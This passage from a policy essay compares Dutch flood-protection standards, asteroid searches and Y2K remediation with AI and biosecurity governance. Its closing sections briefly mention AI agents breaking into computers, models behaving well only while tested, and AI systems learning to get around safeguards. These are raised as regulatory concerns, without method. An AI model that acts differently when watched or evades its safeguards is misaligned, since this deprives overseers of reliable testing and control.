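Multiplying the first three gives about 198,500 guilders. Dividing by 24.2 billion gives 0.0000082, or roughly 1 in 120,000 a year. Politicians chose 1 in 10,000. The same figures show what that choice cost, in millions of guilders:

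| Dike height | Yearly chance of flooding | Cost of raising | Expected future damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m, as in 1953 | 1 in 50 | 0 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| 5.00 m, the chosen standard | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 161 | 341 |
| 5.83 m, the calculated best | 1 in 120,000 | 213 | 13 | 226 |

The politicians' standard was twelve times laxer than the calculated best but still achieved more than 99% of the possible saving, so in this example having a standard mattered far more than getting it exactly right.

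But Van Dantzig's model was too simple. He considered only water coming over the top of a dike, but water can also seep under it and wash it out from below. River dikes built for water levels expected once in 1,250 years often turned out to have about a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, according to TU Delft. Eijgenraam calls Van Dantzig's solution "incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. The calculation has to include when to raise the dikes again, because a growing economy has more to lose each year.

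Many of the other Dutch standards were not based on such a calculation. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) recounts that the commission set the standards for the rest of the coast by comparing possible damage, without considering the cost of protection. Another committee chose a standard of 1 in 1,250 for the upper rivers, partly because earlier dike works had spoiled the landscape. All the standards became law in 1996.

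In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every flood protection standard at least ten times stricter. Researchers compared the costs and benefits and found that only three regions needed stricter standards. Bos and Zwaneveld say this finding saved €7.8 billion. The estimates were uncertain (Kind's 80% range for a typical standard ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000), but they were precise enough to show that the rivers needed more protection and much of the coast did not. The government accepted the results in 2014, and since 2017 the legal standards have referred to the chance of an actual flood.

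The second committee did win a permanent organisation. A law in force since 2012 provides for a Delta Fund and a Delta Commissioner, who proposes a programme every year. The fund is due to average more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, and the government extends it by a year every year, according to the Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act*. About 45% of the fund goes to maintenance and overheads, which American preparedness budgets often neglect.

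The Netherlands has had no flood comparable to the one in 1953 since then, but this is limited evidence that its newer defences worked. If the old dikes had a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year, the country would still have had about a 23% chance of going 73 years without a flood. A storm in December 2013 provides better evidence, because the defences held when it raised the sea to its highest level since 1953 in several places.

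The Dutch want everyone behind the main dikes to have no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood by 2050. About 80% of people had that protection in 2020, and the Deltaprogramma forecasts 83% by 2030. Progress after 2030 would have to be almost three times as fast to meet the target. Ministers told parliament, in an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that the dike works were broadly on schedule. That could be true even though the share of people protected is rising slowly, because the programme deals with the most dangerous dikes first and these may protect fewer people.

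Money is a larger problem. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimated that its plans to 2050 would cost about €38 billion, against a budget of €29 billion. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said the country should at least double its spending on water, from about 1% of GDP. Two months later, Drimble's *Deltacommissaris laakt lobbyen voor budget grote waterwerken* (2026) reported, he told members of parliament that nobody should have to lobby for such money. Having a commissioner and a fund has evidently not ended the competition for money, even in a country with a worse history of flooding than most.

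### What the successes had in common

| | Asteroids of 1 km | Asteroids of 140 m | Year 2000 | Dutch floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | 90% found | 90% found | Systems that pass a date test | A yearly chance for each area |
| Responsible body | NASA | NASA | Each owner, with a White House council | Government and water authorities |
| Deadline | 2008 | 2020 | 1 January 2000 | 2050 for the present standards |
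| Lasting money | Little needed | Too little for years | One-off, mostly private | A fund extended yearly |
| Industry's interest | No opponents | No opponents | Owners feared their own losses | Mostly favourable, but fishermen objected |
| Visible precursor | Comet hitting Jupiter | The same comet; Chelyabinsk came later | Early date faults | The 1953 flood |
| Result | Reached late | Missed | Few failures, need disputed | No comparable flood, work unfinished |

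The search for smaller asteroids had a target and a deadline, but these were not enough for it to succeed. Not all the successful efforts needed a permanent fund. The year 2000 computer repairs needed money only once, and the search for large asteroids cost so little that NASA could pay for it from a small part of its budget.

The year 2000 problem may have been the easiest of these dangers to act on, because a bank that ignored it would have harmed itself first and because no company could move the deadline of 1 January 2000. Congress, by contrast, could let the 2020 deadline pass.

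The Dutch case is a better test of what a measurable target adds, because the Delta Fund and the commissioner also deal with freshwater shortages. Flood protection has legal standards, but the new Deltaprogramma (2026) still lists setting goals for water availability as a task. Results for freshwater have been worse. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of the measures it examined from the first phase, 2015 to 2021, were late. This fits the idea that a number written into law keeps a programme moving. But farmers, cities and nature also compete for water during shortages, and the freshwater programme is much younger, so the missing target may not be the main cause of the delays.

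The measures that did get built still made the dry summer of 2026 considerably less damaging, according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), though that is the programme's own assessment.

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember efforts that succeeded or became famous and forget campaigns that had the same advantages and failed. The levees of New Orleans are a counterexample. Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, and Congress authorized new defences that year. The Army Corps of Engineers was responsible for the levees, which had to withstand a defined storm. The Corps expected to finish in about 13 years, but it was still building when Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005, and some of the walls it had completed collapsed under less water than they were designed to hold.

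Three cases could not prove what caused success, even if they were chosen without bias. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and three cases cover at most three of those combinations. The same cases would equally fit the theory that success depended on involving astronomers, programmers or mathematicians. The comparison is more useful for finding what AI policy and biosecurity lack than for predicting whether they will succeed.

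### How AI and engineered pandemics compare

Biological and AI catastrophes have both had visible precursors. The anthrax letters of 2001 showed that someone would use a pathogen as a weapon, and Covid-19 showed how much harm a pandemic can do, whatever its origin. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These break-ins are a less convincing warning than the 1953 flood, which showed the Dutch that the sea could cause a disaster. A sceptic can accept that every break-in happened and still doubt that anything far worse will follow.

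Measurable targets are possible for parts of biosecurity. The government could require DNA suppliers to catch, say, 99% of the dangerous orders that testers send them, and the tests under the new federal screening policy are a step towards that. But nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic the way the Dutch estimate the chance of a flood. The Dutch had decades of tide measurements and could reasonably assume that the next storm would resemble earlier ones, whereas an engineered pathogen might have no precedent.

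An overall safety standard like the Dutch one would be even harder to set for AI, because it would require estimates of the chance that a model causes a disaster and the damage it would do, and experts disagree about both by factors of thousands. The astronomers' counting method could help estimate what share of a model's detectable flaws testers have found. If one team finds 40 serious flaws and a second, independent team has already found 30 of those, then the second team has probably found about three-quarters of all the flaws that such tests can reveal. Regulators could require testers to find a minimum share. But the estimate would be too high if both teams overlooked the same kind of flaw, and it would mean little if the model behaved well only while people were testing it.

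The bodies responsible for AI safety and biosecurity are weak compared with NASA or the Dutch water authorities. CAISI, which tests AI models, is tiny, and responsibility for biosecurity is split among the health department, NIST and others. Neither field has funding as secure as the Delta Fund. Both have some deadlines, such as October 2027 for the full DNA screening policy and the dates under the White House Accord, but governments and companies can postpone them.

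The interests of industry differ even more. Companies repaired their computers in 1999 mainly to protect themselves. An AI developer's interests partly overlap with the public's, because it also loses if its model causes a scandal. But it loses sales now if it slows down, while other people would bear much of the loss from a catastrophe. DNA suppliers face a milder version of the same problem.

The 1998 legal protection for good-faith disclosures may be the easiest measure to copy. AI developers that report a dangerous failure also risk giving evidence to people who want to sue them. Congress could protect the report from use in lawsuits while keeping developers liable for the harm, which should make them more willing to report without making them more careless. This protection would probably work best alongside a duty to report, because a developer that discloses a failure could still lose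 customers.

The greatest difference is that the older dangers, such as asteroids and floods, did not react to what people did about them. Someone trying to make a pathogen can look for the one supplier that doesn't screen orders, so a standard that stops 99% of dangerous orders may stop far fewer than 99% of determined attackers. A capable AI system might also learn to get around its safeguards, and developers keep releasing more capable ones. A standard for either danger would soon be out of date if it were calculated once and reviewed only every six years, the interval at which the Dutch review their strategy.

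Each older effort also largely worked even if other countries did nothing. American telescopes can find an asteroid that threatens any country, and Dutch dikes protect the Netherlands regardless of what Belgium builds. But a country that enforces excellent standards for AI and engineered pathogens can still be harmed by a model or virus made elsewhere.
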